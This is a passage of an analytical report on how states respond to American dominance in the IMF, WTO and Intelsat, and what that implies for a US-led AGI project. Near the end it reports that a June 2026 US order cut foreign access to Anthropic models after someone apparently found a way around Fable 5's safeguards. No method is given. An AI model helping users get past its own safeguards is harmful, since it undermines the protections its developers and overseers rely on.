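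The terms of the later rescues caused more resentment. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that major shareholders had discussed the Indonesian and Korean programmes directly with IMF management, and sometimes with the borrowing governments. The evaluators thought this appropriate for such large and risky loans. In South Korea, early American involvement probably made it easier for Washington to organise an agreement among foreign banks to postpone repayment. In Indonesia, members of the Executive Board pressed for more conditions on how the country ran its economy, and the evaluators concluded that this may have contributed to there being too many conditions. The evaluators did not attribute the pressure to the United States alone, so the episode is weak evidence of an American override.

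In September 1997, officials at an IMF meeting in Hong Kong discussed Japan's proposal for an Asian Monetary Fund of up to $100 billion that could lend without American or IMF approval. American officials feared that the fund would undercut the tough conditions on IMF loans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asian Nations Plan to Set Up Money Fund* (1997). The United States had no vote on what Asian governments did with their own money, but Moss, drawing on a 2003 study by Phillip Lipscy, describes how the US Treasury worked to stop the plan. Japan gave it up within months. The Treasury's effort resembles the agenda control that Moe describes.

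Hughes, who studies Japan's foreign policy, attributes the defeat to Chinese and European opposition as well as American. According to an East-West Center analysis, China had to consider its relations with Washington while it was negotiating its entry to the WTO. Chinese officials asked Japan to wait until they had decided, but the Japanese official in charge went ahead without them. The economist Nellor considers the American position arguably reasonable at the time, because Asian finance officials were still in denial about the crisis.

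The region's governments returned to the idea in 2000 with the Chiang Mai Initiative, a set of agreements between pairs of countries to lend each other dollars in exchange for local currency. In 2010 they merged these into a single $120 billion arrangement, and later doubled it to $240 billion. Japan and China have each promised $76.8 billion, South Korea $38.4 billion, and the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations $48 billion together, according to The Vibes, a Malaysian news site. Members keep the money in their own reserves until one of them asks for it.

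No member has ever asked the fund for money. AMRO (2026), the office that monitors the region's economies for the fund, confirms that members have not activated it since 2010, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. AMRO attributes this partly to the region's resilience and partly to the other sources of money available.

The fund is also less independent of the IMF than its size suggests. At first a member could borrow only 20% of its maximum without an IMF programme, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines*. The limit is now 40%, so Thailand, which can draw at most about $22.8 billion, could get about $9.1 billion without the IMF, roughly half of what it needed in 1997. AMRO describes the link to the IMF as a safeguard, because the fund began without its own system for setting loan conditions. Japan and China, which would provide most of the money, have therefore relied on the IMF,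 even though the fund was supposed to reduce the need for it.

Countries protected themselves more effectively by building up their own reserves. South Korea's official reserves rose from about $20 billion at the end of 1997 to more than $260 billion ten years later. A government can spend its reserves without anyone else's approval, but holding them is expensive. If Korea earned three percentage points less on the extra $240 billion than it could have earned elsewhere, holding that money cost it about $7 billion a year. AMRO puts the region's potential crisis-fighting resources at more than $8.6 trillion, of which the Chiang Mai fund makes up less than 3%.

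Even with large reserves, Korea still depended on the United States. When the global financial crisis reached Korea in 2008, it avoided the IMF by borrowing dollars from the US Federal Reserve. Stone points out that the Federal Reserve is legally independent of presidential control, which made this help less political than a loan from the Treasury.

Not all of the region's saving was a response to the IMF. China did not need a rescue in 1997, and its reserves grew largely because it exported far more than it imported and bought dollars to keep its currency from rising. Korea and Thailand had been through IMF programmes, so their saving is more likely to have been a response.

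Today the fund also serves purposes that have little to do with 1997. In 2025 its members approved a quick-loan facility that can use currencies other than the dollar, including the Chinese renminbi. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted experts who called the region's financial cooperation a counterweight to American pressure. This is better evidence of what Beijing wants from the fund than of what smaller members want. Interest in a full Asian Monetary Fund has also revived, but Japan is less eager to lead it than it was in 1997, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The rekindled appetite for an Asian Monetary Fund*.

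### The delayed IMF reform and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

The second case began with a reform that the US government supported. During the global financial crisis, the IMF's members approved a tripling of its resources. Much of the money came from the United States, Europe, Japan and China. Stone notes that the members did this by enlarging the Fund's credit lines, which carry no votes, and left quotas unchanged. China therefore lent more without gaining a larger share of the votes.

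In December 2010 the IMF's governors voted to double quotas and to shift about six percentage points of the total to emerging economies. This would make China the third-largest shareholder, while the United States would keep its veto. But like the later increase of 2023, the reform needed American consent through an act of Congress, which did not pass until December 2015. The new quotas took effect in January 2016, more than five years after the vote.

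Other governments complained about the delay at successive IMF meetings. But the United States was using a veto that the formal rules gave it, so the delay was not an override. The Obama administration wanted the reform, which shows that a dominant state can damage an organisation simply because one branch of its government fails to act.

Several of the countries that stood to gain votes built their own institutions while they waited. In July 2014 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to set up a development bank and a $100 billion reserve pool. The pool has the same weakness as the Chiang Mai fund, since a member can draw only 30% of its maximum without an IMF programme.

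China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in October 2013. American officials lobbied allies to stay out, arguing that the bank might have low standards for lending and environmental protection. Britain announced on 12 March 2015 that it would join anyway. Germany, France and Italy followed within a week, and South Korea and Australia by the end of the month. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members and planned capital of $100 billion. Of the major American allies, only Japan and Canada had stayed out, and Canada joined later.

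The speed of these decisions suggests that allies had been waiting for one another. In the earlier example of ten states shut out of an organisation, a rival was worth joining only if at least five states left together. Here, China was rich enough to make the bank viable by itself, so Britain could join without first organising a coalition. Britain's decision then made it less risky for the others to defy Washington.

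Britain, France and Germany joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank even though the US Congress's delay in approving the IMF reform protected their position in the Fund. The reform would reduce their voting shares, and European countries had promised to give up two seats on the Executive Board. Their membership therefore does not fit well with the explanation that the bank was punishment for the delay. They had other reasons to join, including contracts for their companies and, in Britain's case, the hope that London would become a centre for trading renminbi.

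China's own aims also explain much of why it founded the bank. Its construction companies were looking for work abroad, and it wanted influence in Asia in proportion to its economy. It took about 26% of the bank's votes, and the most important decisions require 75%, so it has a veto like the one the United States has at the IMF. Members who disliked the American veto were willing to accept this one. The delay probably helped China by giving it a respectable argument that existing lenders would not make room for it, but China might well have founded the bank anyway.

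The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank did not replace the IMF, because it lends for roads, power plants and similar projects and cannot rescue a country in a currency crisis. Many lenders already financed such projects, and the bank funded many of its early ones jointly with the World Bank. None of the U.S. allies that joined it left the older institutions.

The delay may still have hurt the United States. In March 2015 Treasury Secretary Jack Lew told Congress that it was weakening American credibility and influence, and Congress approved the reform nine months later. But supporters had made similar arguments for years, and Congress passed the reform in a large spending bill, along with demands for stricter rules on very large IMF loans. The new bank may have sped up the decision, though nobody can say by how much.

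### The WTO's missing appeal court

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts hears the case. The losing side could once appeal to the Appellate Body, whose rulings were effectively final. In *Institutional innovation in response to backlash*, Pelc (2024) describes how the United States pushed for binding rulings when governments negotiated this process, while Canada, the European Union and Japan wanted appeals as protection against bad rulings. The United States accepted appeals on the understanding that they would be rare, but losing parties were soon appealing most cases.

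American officials came to believe that the Appellate Body was creating obligations that members had never accepted. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member. The Trump administration blocked all appointments from 2017, and as members' terms ended, too few remained by December 2019 to hear appeals. The Biden administration continued the blockade, so it cannot be attributed to one president. On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the selection process for the 100th time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). According to Kanth's 2025 article for the Third World Network, *WTO*, some 130 countries had backed an earlier attempt to fill the seats.

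The formal rules allowed this too, because appointments need consensus. But it freed the United States, and every other member, from rules they had agreed to treat as binding. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that does not exist, which stops the case. Lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Pelc counted 18 such appeals, eight of them by the United States. By September 2026 the number had reached 25, including four in the previous year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

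A group of WTO members led by the European Union began talks as the Appellate Body closed, and their substitute took effect within months, on 30 April 2020 (European Commission, *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective*, 2020). It relies on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, an almost unused clause that lets two members settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. Members of the arrangement promise to use this clause for appeals between them. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each case, and the parties must accept their ruling. Because the clause already existed, the group did not need a vote of the WTO membership or new national laws.

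The arrangement, known as the MPIA, started with 16 participants, counting the European Union as one. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought it to 62 of the WTO's 166 members, and those 62 account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The 62 include both the European Union and its 27 member states, so they represent 35 separate decisions to join. China, Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil belong, while the United States, India, South Korea and Indonesia do not.

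The arrangement had resolved only two appeals by March 2026, according to a WTO announcement reposted in EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. In the first, Colombia appealed after the European Union had challenged its duties on frozen fries. The second was between the European Union and China over patents. WTO head Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala argues that the number of appeals is a poor measure of its success, because the main achievement is that participants have promised not to appeal into the void.

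Pelc tested whether that promise changes behaviour by comparing the trade measures that countries took towards one another. He found that after the arrangement began, participants imposed fewer harmful measures on each other and introduced more liberalising ones than other pairs of countries did. The difference grew over time. This is some evidence of deterrence, but governments choose whether to join, and those that join may already have intended to treat each other better.

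He also found that countries were more likely to join if other participants had taken many measures they might want to challenge. Countries that had taken many harmful measures themselves were no less likely to join. This counts against the view that joining was mainly a symbolic protest against the United States. In his analysis, Japan was the most likely country to join after the founders, and it joined in 2023.

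The substitute appeal arrangement does not help a country in a dispute with the United States, which has not joined it. The United States has brought 124 complaints at the WTO, nearly a fifth of the total, and has been the respondent in even more. In November 2026 members considered Brazil's request for a panel on additional American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil belongs to the arrangement, but if it won before a panel, the United States could still block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

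Use of the wider system has also fallen. Members have brought 55 new cases since the Appellate Body stopped working, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). That is about eight a year, compared with about 24 before 2020. The American blockade is the most obvious change between the two periods, and a government has less reason to spend years on a case if the loser can block the result. Some governments may also prefer to negotiate, as Okonjo-Iweala suggests.

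American officials attacked the substitute as an imitation of the Appellate Body and objected to its use of WTO staff and money. But Pelc notes that they could have used the WTO's budget committee more aggressively to restrict it. European Union members together pay about 31% of the WTO's budget and the United States about 12%, so a serious fight over money would have put other American interests in the organisation at risk.

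The European Union, the largest builder of the alternative, kept some of the freedom that it criticised the United States for taking. It changed its law so that it could retaliate quickly against countries outside the arrangement that appealed its cases into the void, although such retaliation would probably break WTO rules. In August 2020 it appealed into the void itself, in a case that Russia had brought.

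None of this has led Washington to lift the blockade. The substitute may still affect the eventual settlement, because negotiators working on reform have borrowed some of its features, such as limits on the time and length of proceedings. Its participants do not want it to be permanent, and their ministers called a reformed dispute system for all members their "priority objective" in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026).

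### American withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

In these cases the United States stayed in the organisation, but in 2025 and 2026 it began to leave many others. On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), which took effect on 22 January 2026. In July 2025 his government announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 2026. On 7 January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system, including the treaty under which governments negotiate on climate change.

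At the WHO, the remaining members tried to keep the organisation going. In May 2025 they agreed to raise their regular membership fees by 20%, and China promised $500 million over five years. They also adopted a pandemic preparedness agreement without the United States, after three years of negotiation. But they cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Two years of the Chinese pledge, or $200 million, would cover less than a fifth of that cut even if it all went to the regular budget.

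One member, Argentina, announced in February 2025 that it would follow the United States out of the WHO. This fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that one withdrawal makes others more likely, but Argentina was also politically close to the United States. Most other governments had no reason to found a rival, because they already had the WHO's staff, offices and rules and needed only to replace the American share of its funding.

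### Building without leaving

Economic change explains some of these alternatives better than American conduct does. Asian governments could build a $240 billion fund in the 2010s because they had become much richer since 1997, and China would have wanted its own bank in any case. The WTO substitute is the best evidence of a response to the United States. It copied most of the Appellate Body's procedures and appeared within five months of that body's closure, too soon for a shift in economic weight to explain it.

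Members also build workarounds against states that are not dominant. A ban on customs duties for digital products such as software and films lapsed at the end of March 2026 because WTO members could not agree to extend it. Rich countries wanted to make it permanent, while developing countries worried about lost revenue. A group of 67 members has since moved to apply an e-commerce agreement among themselves. The United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have questioned the agreement's status at the WTO, according to the Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

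In nearly every case, the members that built an alternative also stayed in the original organisation. The Chiang Mai fund depends on the IMF for larger loans, and the WTO substitute relies on the WTO's rules, staff and budget. A government that left the IMF or the WTO would therefore lose part of the alternative too.

An alternative of this kind can even loosen the limit on the dominant state. In the worked example from the formal models, the weaker member accepts overrides in at most 30% of periods. If a workaround inside the organisation reduces the damage, so that the member gets −2 instead of −10 in a period with an override, it will accept overrides in up to 50% of periods. A rival that members can use after leaving has the opposite effect, because it raises the outside option and so reduces how often they will accept overrides. The WTO substitute is mostly a workaround inside the organisation.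 It protects its participants from one another and makes the organisation more worth staying in, while leaving the United States free to continue the blockade.

Reserves are closer to the second kind, because a government keeps them whatever happens at the IMF. But only countries with large export earnings or capital inflows can easily accumulate them.

Alternatives also fail if the dominant state can punish the people who use them. After the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions, European governments set up a payment system called INSTEX so that companies could trade with Iran without using dollars. By most accounts INSTEX failed, largely because European banks feared provoking the United States, and the governments could not make them use it. Pelc contrasts INSTEX with the WTO substitute.

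## Intelsat, a technology consortium that began under American control

Intelsat was a consortium of governments and telephone operators that owned and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. When it began in 1964, the United States held a majority of the votes, an American company was the manager, and no other Western country had suitable rockets. By the end of 1979, the United States had lost all three advantages. Intelsat's formal rules changed far more than those in the trade and finance cases, although the United States had started well ahead in the technology.

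### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States could have built the satellite system alone. A 1962 law created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, and required it to set up a global system with other countries. COMSAT (1978), the company's account of its first fifteen years, dates the company's founding as a privately owned firm to 1 February 1963. In June 1964 Comsat raised $200 million from investors, as much as Intelsat's founding agreement later estimated the whole system would cost. Comsat had also ordered the first satellite before other governments signed anything.

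Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a historical report from a research group that studies advanced AI, attributes the choice mainly to the Cold War. Two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. The United States was ahead in satellite communication. A system that served poor countries would also spread American influence there, and imposing it on them would have undermined that influence.

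The government also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly. AT&T planned medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. Its network would mostly have served rich countries. Officials preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations. The American military also wanted geostationary satellites.

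Even a purely American system would have needed some foreign consent. Other countries had to build ground stations or let American firms build them, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave each state one vote. But the United States committed itself to working with partners before consulting any of them, so foreign pressure cannot explain that decision. Foreign pressure mattered later, when governments negotiated the terms of the partnership.

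### The interim terms of 1964

Washington chose whom to negotiate with and kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to delay them and developing countries to demand equal votes. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. Several had colonial cable and radio networks to protect, but refusing to join would not have stopped the satellites. Washington therefore had what Gruber calls go-it-alone power.

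The treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), gave each investor a quota that set its share of costs, ownership and votes. Comsat had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Quotas reflected expected long-distance telephone traffic. Forethought notes that the calculation included American domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised Comsat's share.

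Most decisions of the governing committee needed only a majority of the votes cast, which Comsat had by itself once enough other members attended. On 14 important subjects, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, a proposal needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own vote, or 73.5% at the start. Comsat had 61%, so it could veto these proposals but not pass them alone. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so Comsat also needed some European votes. The Europeans had 30.5% and could block a proposal if they all opposed it.

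For some decisions about getting the first global system into service, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply the missing votes without any European support. The United States had insisted on including the three in the talks as a counterweight to Europe, so the lower margin was probably set to match their votes.

Countries that joined later could hold up to 17% of the votes in total, taken proportionally from the founders, so Comsat's share could never fall below 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%. (Forethought gives Comsat's initial share as 60.1%, which would have allowed it to fall just below half, but the treaty's annex has 61.0%.) New members also weakened the Europeans, because once newcomers from other regions held about 4.4% of the votes, Comsat could get the 12.5 points it needed from them and the three non-European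 founders, without any European votes.

The committee made most decisions unanimously, but members could predict who would win a vote, and that probably affected what they agreed to without one.

As manager, Comsat drafted the yearly programme and budget, recommended the type of satellite, chose contractors and signed the contracts. Contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval. A dissatisfied government could leave on three months' notice, but its telephone operator still had to pay towards contracts already signed. If there was no agreement on the sum, the committee set it under a rule that gave Comsat a veto.

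In return, the other members got a promise to renegotiate. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and members would aim to have new terms in force by 1 January 1970. Those terms were to give every member a chance to help determine general policy. But the interim agreement would stay in force until the members replaced it, so the United States had little to lose from slow talks.

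According to Forethought, everyone expected the American lead to shrink and Europe's bargaining position to improve. American negotiators therefore tried to make the interim period as long as possible, while the Europeans accepted poor terms because they expected better ones later.

A hypothetical example shows when such a trade makes sense. Suppose membership is worth 3 units a year to a weaker member under the interim terms and 7 a year afterwards, while staying out is worth 4 a year. Over 20 years, staying out gives it 80. Joining gives it 120 if the new terms arrive after five years (15 plus 105), but only 60 if they never arrive. The member gains from joining as long as the new terms arrive in less than 15 years, so the dominant state has plenty of room to delay even if its promise is real.

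### What the other members disliked

Intelsat's weaker members had little reason to complain about overrides, because the formal rules already gave the United States most of what it wanted. They complained mainly about the rules themselves and about Comsat's two roles, since it proposed contracts as manager and then voted on them as the largest investor. Comsat also preferred to do research in its own laboratories. Under pressure from other members, it raised the share of research it contracted out from 13% in 1968 to 50% in 1972.

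European governments wanted work for their industries but got very little at first. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), an internal memorandum, reports that firms outside the United States received no contracts for the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3% of the work on the second, 6% on the third and between 28% and 37% on the fourth. By 1972 Americans supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, but the organisation spent 92% of its money in the United States. The 92% figure may cover more than satellite procurement, which would explain why it suggests a smaller foreign share than the memorandum reports for the fourth generation.

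The rules on contracts treated every country alike. Comsat had to seek the best equipment at the best price, and considered members' quotas only when bids were equally good. American firms usually made the better bid because they could draw on years of research by NASA. The rules therefore favoured the United States as long as its firms were ahead.

Members had also agreed to develop a single global system, and the United States used its ability to launch satellites to protect that system. In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson approved National Security Action Memorandum 338, which barred help that was likely to significantly advance other countries' communications satellites. Governments that received technical help had to promise in writing to follow Intelsat's rules when using it. These restrictions resemble the agenda control that Moe describes, because they kept members from improving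 their outside options.

### How they gained bargaining power

American officials soon worried that this policy would produce the rival it was meant to prevent. In May 1966 Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international affairs, warned that Europe might devote its whole space effort to competing with the United States. He wanted to give the Europeans as little cause for concern as possible before the renegotiation. Edward Welsh, of the council that advised the president on space, thought regional satellite systems were coming anyway. If the United States did not encourage them to join Intelsat, he expected the global system to fail rather than the regional ones.

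In July 1967 Johnson approved a looser version of the directive. This is more direct evidence of restraint than the lending records, because the officials' reasons are on record. They expected their partners to build an alternative and argued for concessions to prevent it. But the change was small, and some officials also hoped that civilian rockets would divert European money from nuclear missiles.

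The most visible threat was Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites that France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build together. AAAR (2014), a French summary of the project's history, presents it as one of the regional networks that France promoted to counter American dominance of Intelsat. The CIA believed the two governments also wanted to catch up in aerospace technology and win more of Intelsat's contracts.

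Symphonie was a weak rival to Intelsat. By 1970 its cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and the first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. Each satellite would carry two television channels, compared with 12 on the latest Intelsat model. A rule that French and German firms must receive equal shares of the work caused part of the delay. Yet the credible prospect of a rival gave the partners leverage before Symphonie was finished. The CIA concluded that pressure from Symphonie's backers, other West European countries and Japan had led Intelsat's members to accept regional systems in principle.

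### The agreement of 1971

Talks on permanent terms began in Washington in February 1969. *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) records one argument for continuity, that Comsat had conducted Intelsat's business effectively by acting on the members' behalf and could continue to do so. Japan and Australia, which Washington had brought into the 1964 talks to balance Europe, offered a compromise in 1970 that became the basis of the final text.

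The new agreement opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973, three years later than planned. The table compares its main terms, as given in Intelsat's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), with the 1964 terms.

| Matter | Interim terms | Permanent terms |
|---|---|---|
| Largest member's votes | 61% at first, never below about 50.6% | At most 40% on the board |
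| Important decisions | Comsat's votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 in some cases after 60 days | Four or more governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Bodies with equal votes | None | An assembly of governments and a meeting of investors |
| Manager | Comsat, with no end date | Comsat until February 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Separate satellite systems | Members committed to a single system | Possible after consultation |

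Each member's share of the votes on the new Board of Governors was based on its use of the satellites, and the board divided any votes above the 40% cap equally among the other governors. With 40%, the United States could still deny a proposal the two-thirds it needed, but the proposal could pass anyway if all but three governors supported it. On a board of 20, the United States could therefore no longer veto a decision alone and needed three other governors to help block it.

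The voting cap accounts for only part of the decline in American control. By 1972 the United States supplied 52% of the capital, down from 61%, as more countries joined. The cap, which the other members won by bargaining, then reduced its voting power to 40% even though its share of use was higher.

The other members did not get everything they wanted. The assembly gave each government one vote, but on most subjects it could only express views or make recommendations, while the board controlled satellites, contracts and budgets. European firms got no guaranteed share of the work. Until a director general took office, which had to happen by the end of 1976, Intelsat's senior official could watch Comsat negotiate major contracts but could not take part or supervise it. The headquarters also stayed in Washington.

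### Conditions for launching Symphonie

The new freedom to build separate systems helped only states that could put satellites into orbit. In 1968 Symphonie's directors asked NASA for two launches. NASA replied in October that it would provide them for a fee if both sides agreed that the project was experimental and if the Europeans followed Intelsat's rules in any later use of the system. The directors took this as a refusal to launch a working commercial satellite.

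American suspicions about the project were well founded. The CIA memorandum reports that within months of calling the project purely experimental, its sponsors were privately describing it as the first phase of an operational system. France hoped to carry calls and television between African countries, many of them its former colonies. *SYMPHONIE A+B*, a page by the German space agency DLR, still describes the satellites as experimental.

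Washington also worried about precedent. A declassified memorandum in the National Archives warned that if Europeans thought the United States had agreed to launch a Canadian satellite wholly independent of Intelsat, Washington could not deny them the same help. Limiting that help to domestic systems would look like discrimination in favour of Canadians and Americans.

The United States tightened its conditions for launching European satellites during the talks over Intelsat's permanent terms. In October 1970 Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, wrote that the United States would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat made a negative finding, which European negotiators understood to mean a two-thirds vote against the project. In February 1971 he wrote that the project needed two-thirds in favour. If all 77 members voted, Europe would have needed 26 votes under its reading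 of the October terms and 52 under the February terms.

Under the 1971 agreement, the assembly's findings on separate systems were only recommendations. American launch policy gave them more force, because a European satellite without a favourable vote might have no rocket to launch it. The United States used this structural power to recover some of the control it was giving up in the negotiations. This did not override Intelsat, because its rules did not oblige anyone to provide launches.

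Domestic pressure helps explain the change. Comsat and American aerospace firms opposed helping competitors, and a new White House telecommunications office sided with them against NASA and the State Department. Europe's goodwill also mattered less to President Nixon, who was improving relations with the Soviet Union and faced the first American trade deficit since the nineteenth century. In June 1972 the State Department refused to support a European system that would reach North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean.

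Europe's own rocket, Europa II, failed in November 1971, and European governments cancelled it in April 1973. Symphonie's sponsors asked both the United States and the Soviet Union for a launch, but the earliest Soviet date was 1976. In June 1974 France and West Germany accepted the American terms, confirming that the satellites were experimental and promising to follow Intelsat's decisions if they became operational. The first satellite reached orbit on an American rocket later that year.

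### Did the conditions lead to Ariane?

In July 1973 European governments agreed to develop the rocket that became Ariane. A common account is that they were reacting to American restrictions. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission writes that Washington wanted to prevent Europe from building competing communications satellites, and that France wanted a rocket to secure European independence. According to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, Hubert Curien, who headed the French and later the European space agency, said that Symphonie "helped give 'birth'" to the decision. Curien knew the programme well but also championed it, and Airbus, which published the page, is an aerospace manufacturer.

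The agreement that confined Symphonie to experimental use came almost a year after the Ariane decision, so it cannot have caused that decision. Only NASA's 1968 reply and the State Department's later letters could have. Europe's interest in rockets predated both. Governments began negotiating over a joint launcher in 1960 and ratified an agreement to build one in 1964, a year before the first American directive.

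The other reading puts more weight on European politics. Venditti (2019) finds that complicated industrial, financial and political demands from member states had held back Europe's earlier attempts at independent access to space. At the conference that approved Ariane, Germany wanted a leading role in Spacelab, a laboratory for the American space shuttle, and Britain wanted a maritime communications satellite. France got its rocket as part of the same package. Britain had faced the same American launch policy and still preferred to buy American launches, so the policy alone cannot explain why France wanted to build a rocket.

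Europa's failures had given France's partners a strong reason to give up, and the restrictions probably helped France persuade them to continue. In December 1971 the European space research body had agreed to prefer European rockets only if they cost no more than 125% of foreign ones, a limit that would not apply if the United States refused a launch. A reliable American offer would therefore have made a European rocket much harder to justify, though it might not have changed France's own preference.

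Ariane first flew in 1979, too late to affect the negotiations of 1971, but it soon became a real alternative to American launchers. Intelsat placed an early order, in 1977 according to a participant's recollection in Via Satellite, which made the plan for a commercial launch company more credible. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Satellite-Orbiter Falters and Is Destroyed* called Ariane the space shuttle's top competitor. The same newspaper's *Ariane 3 Rocket Puts Satellites in Orbit* reported that Ariane launched a satellite for an American company in 1988.

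### Galileo and GPS

Satellite navigation took longer to follow the same course. The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Europeans could use GPS for free but had no vote in how it was run, so they could not negotiate better terms from the inside as they had at Intelsat. European Union governments approved their own civilian system, Galileo, in 2002. Washington objected that it could not jam some of the planned signals in a war without disrupting its own military signal, and in 2004 the Europeans agreed to change them. Galileo began providing services only in December 2016. The United States had stopped degrading the GPS signal long before then, partly because it had learned to block the signal in particular areas, so its decision to stop is weak evidence that the European plan restrained it.

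### Why the limits were tight at Intelsat

The renegotiation date solved the coordination problem in the earlier example of ten excluded states. The treaty obliged the United States to bring all the dissatisfied members together in 1969, so they could prepare in advance. Symphonie's backers hoped the project would strengthen their position at the talks.

The United States also needed its partners' ground stations and telephone traffic for as long as the system ran. A transatlantic call earned money only if a ground station at the other end could receive it, and most international traffic was between the United States and Europe. Intelsat had to cover its own costs, while European governments could subsidise a regional system. If they had moved their calls to such a system, the remaining Intelsat members would have had to pay more. The Europeans' ability to withhold traffic gave them continuing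 leverage, even though they could not match American technology.

Rivals could be built soon enough to matter to the negotiators. Symphonie took seven years from agreement to orbit, and Ariane took six from approval to first flight. The first satellite of Eutelsat, a European regional operator, followed in 1983. All took longer than the five years Intelsat needed for global coverage, but they came early enough to compete for much of the later business. If the first system had made all later ones pointless, the prospect of a European satellite in the 1970s would have had little influence on the negotiations in 1969.

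The United States also wanted its partners to take part willingly, because it had founded Intelsat partly to display cooperation. This reason became much weaker when the Cold War ended. The Reagan administration had already allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, and Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

### Forethought's claim about AGI

Forethought calls Intelsat a proof of concept that states can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology and achieve their aims, though it does not claim that a multilateral AGI project would be desirable. The history supports its view of Intelsat. The United States had the money and technology to proceed alone but chose to work with partners. It signed an agreement two years after deciding to seek one, and Intelsat achieved global coverage five years after that. The partners later won better terms from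 the United States.

One success shows that such a project is possible under some conditions, but it is weak evidence of how likely another would be. Forethought acknowledges several differences between Intelsat and an AGI project. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secrets, so Intelsat never had to share the most sensitive technology. The same AGI model might do both office work and military planning, so withholding its military capabilities could mean withholding the whole model. Forethought suggests limiting membership to close allies, but that would exclude many of the states whose goodwill the United States sought through Intelsat.

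The United States needed no allied technology for its satellites, but advanced AI depends on chips from Taiwan and on Dutch machines for making them. Allies could therefore ask for more at the start than Europe did in 1964. Forethought points out that they might also hold out longer, since the Intelsat talks went quickly partly because the two sides were so unequal.

The most important difference between Intelsat and an AGI project may be timing. Intelsat's partners accepted the interim terms because they expected the American lead to shrink, and it did. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to promise future concessions if its lead in AGI were growing. Its partners would also have less power to enforce such a promise.

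The promised terms might even come too late. The United States wanted control in Intelsat's early years because it expected the important choices, above all the type of satellite, to be made then. The interim terms lasted eight and a half years, and Europe could accept the wait because most of the value of satellite communication still lay ahead. In the example above, if all the benefits of membership came in the first five years, a promise of better terms from the sixth year would be worth nothing.

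## What governments could do outside a US-led AGI project

Intelsat's partners won better terms because they could eventually build their own satellites and rockets. A government deciding whether to join or stay in a US-led AGI project would likewise ask what AI it could get without the project. It could use models that developers publish freely, build its own, pool resources with other middle powers (influential states well behind the United States and China in AI), or align with China. It might also control something the project needs.

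### The cut-off of June 2026

Most governments now get advanced AI by buying it from American companies, which is an outside option only while the US government permits the sale. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026), the company shut off both models for all customers, Americans included, to be sure of complying. Anthropic believed the government had acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

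Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The administration also appeared to press OpenAI into limiting its newest model, and later lifted the restrictions on both companies. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model about three months late (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

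The United States cited national security and does not seem to have demanded anything from its allies in return. But the order showed them how quickly the United States could act. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, the European Commission replied that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode a further reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty.

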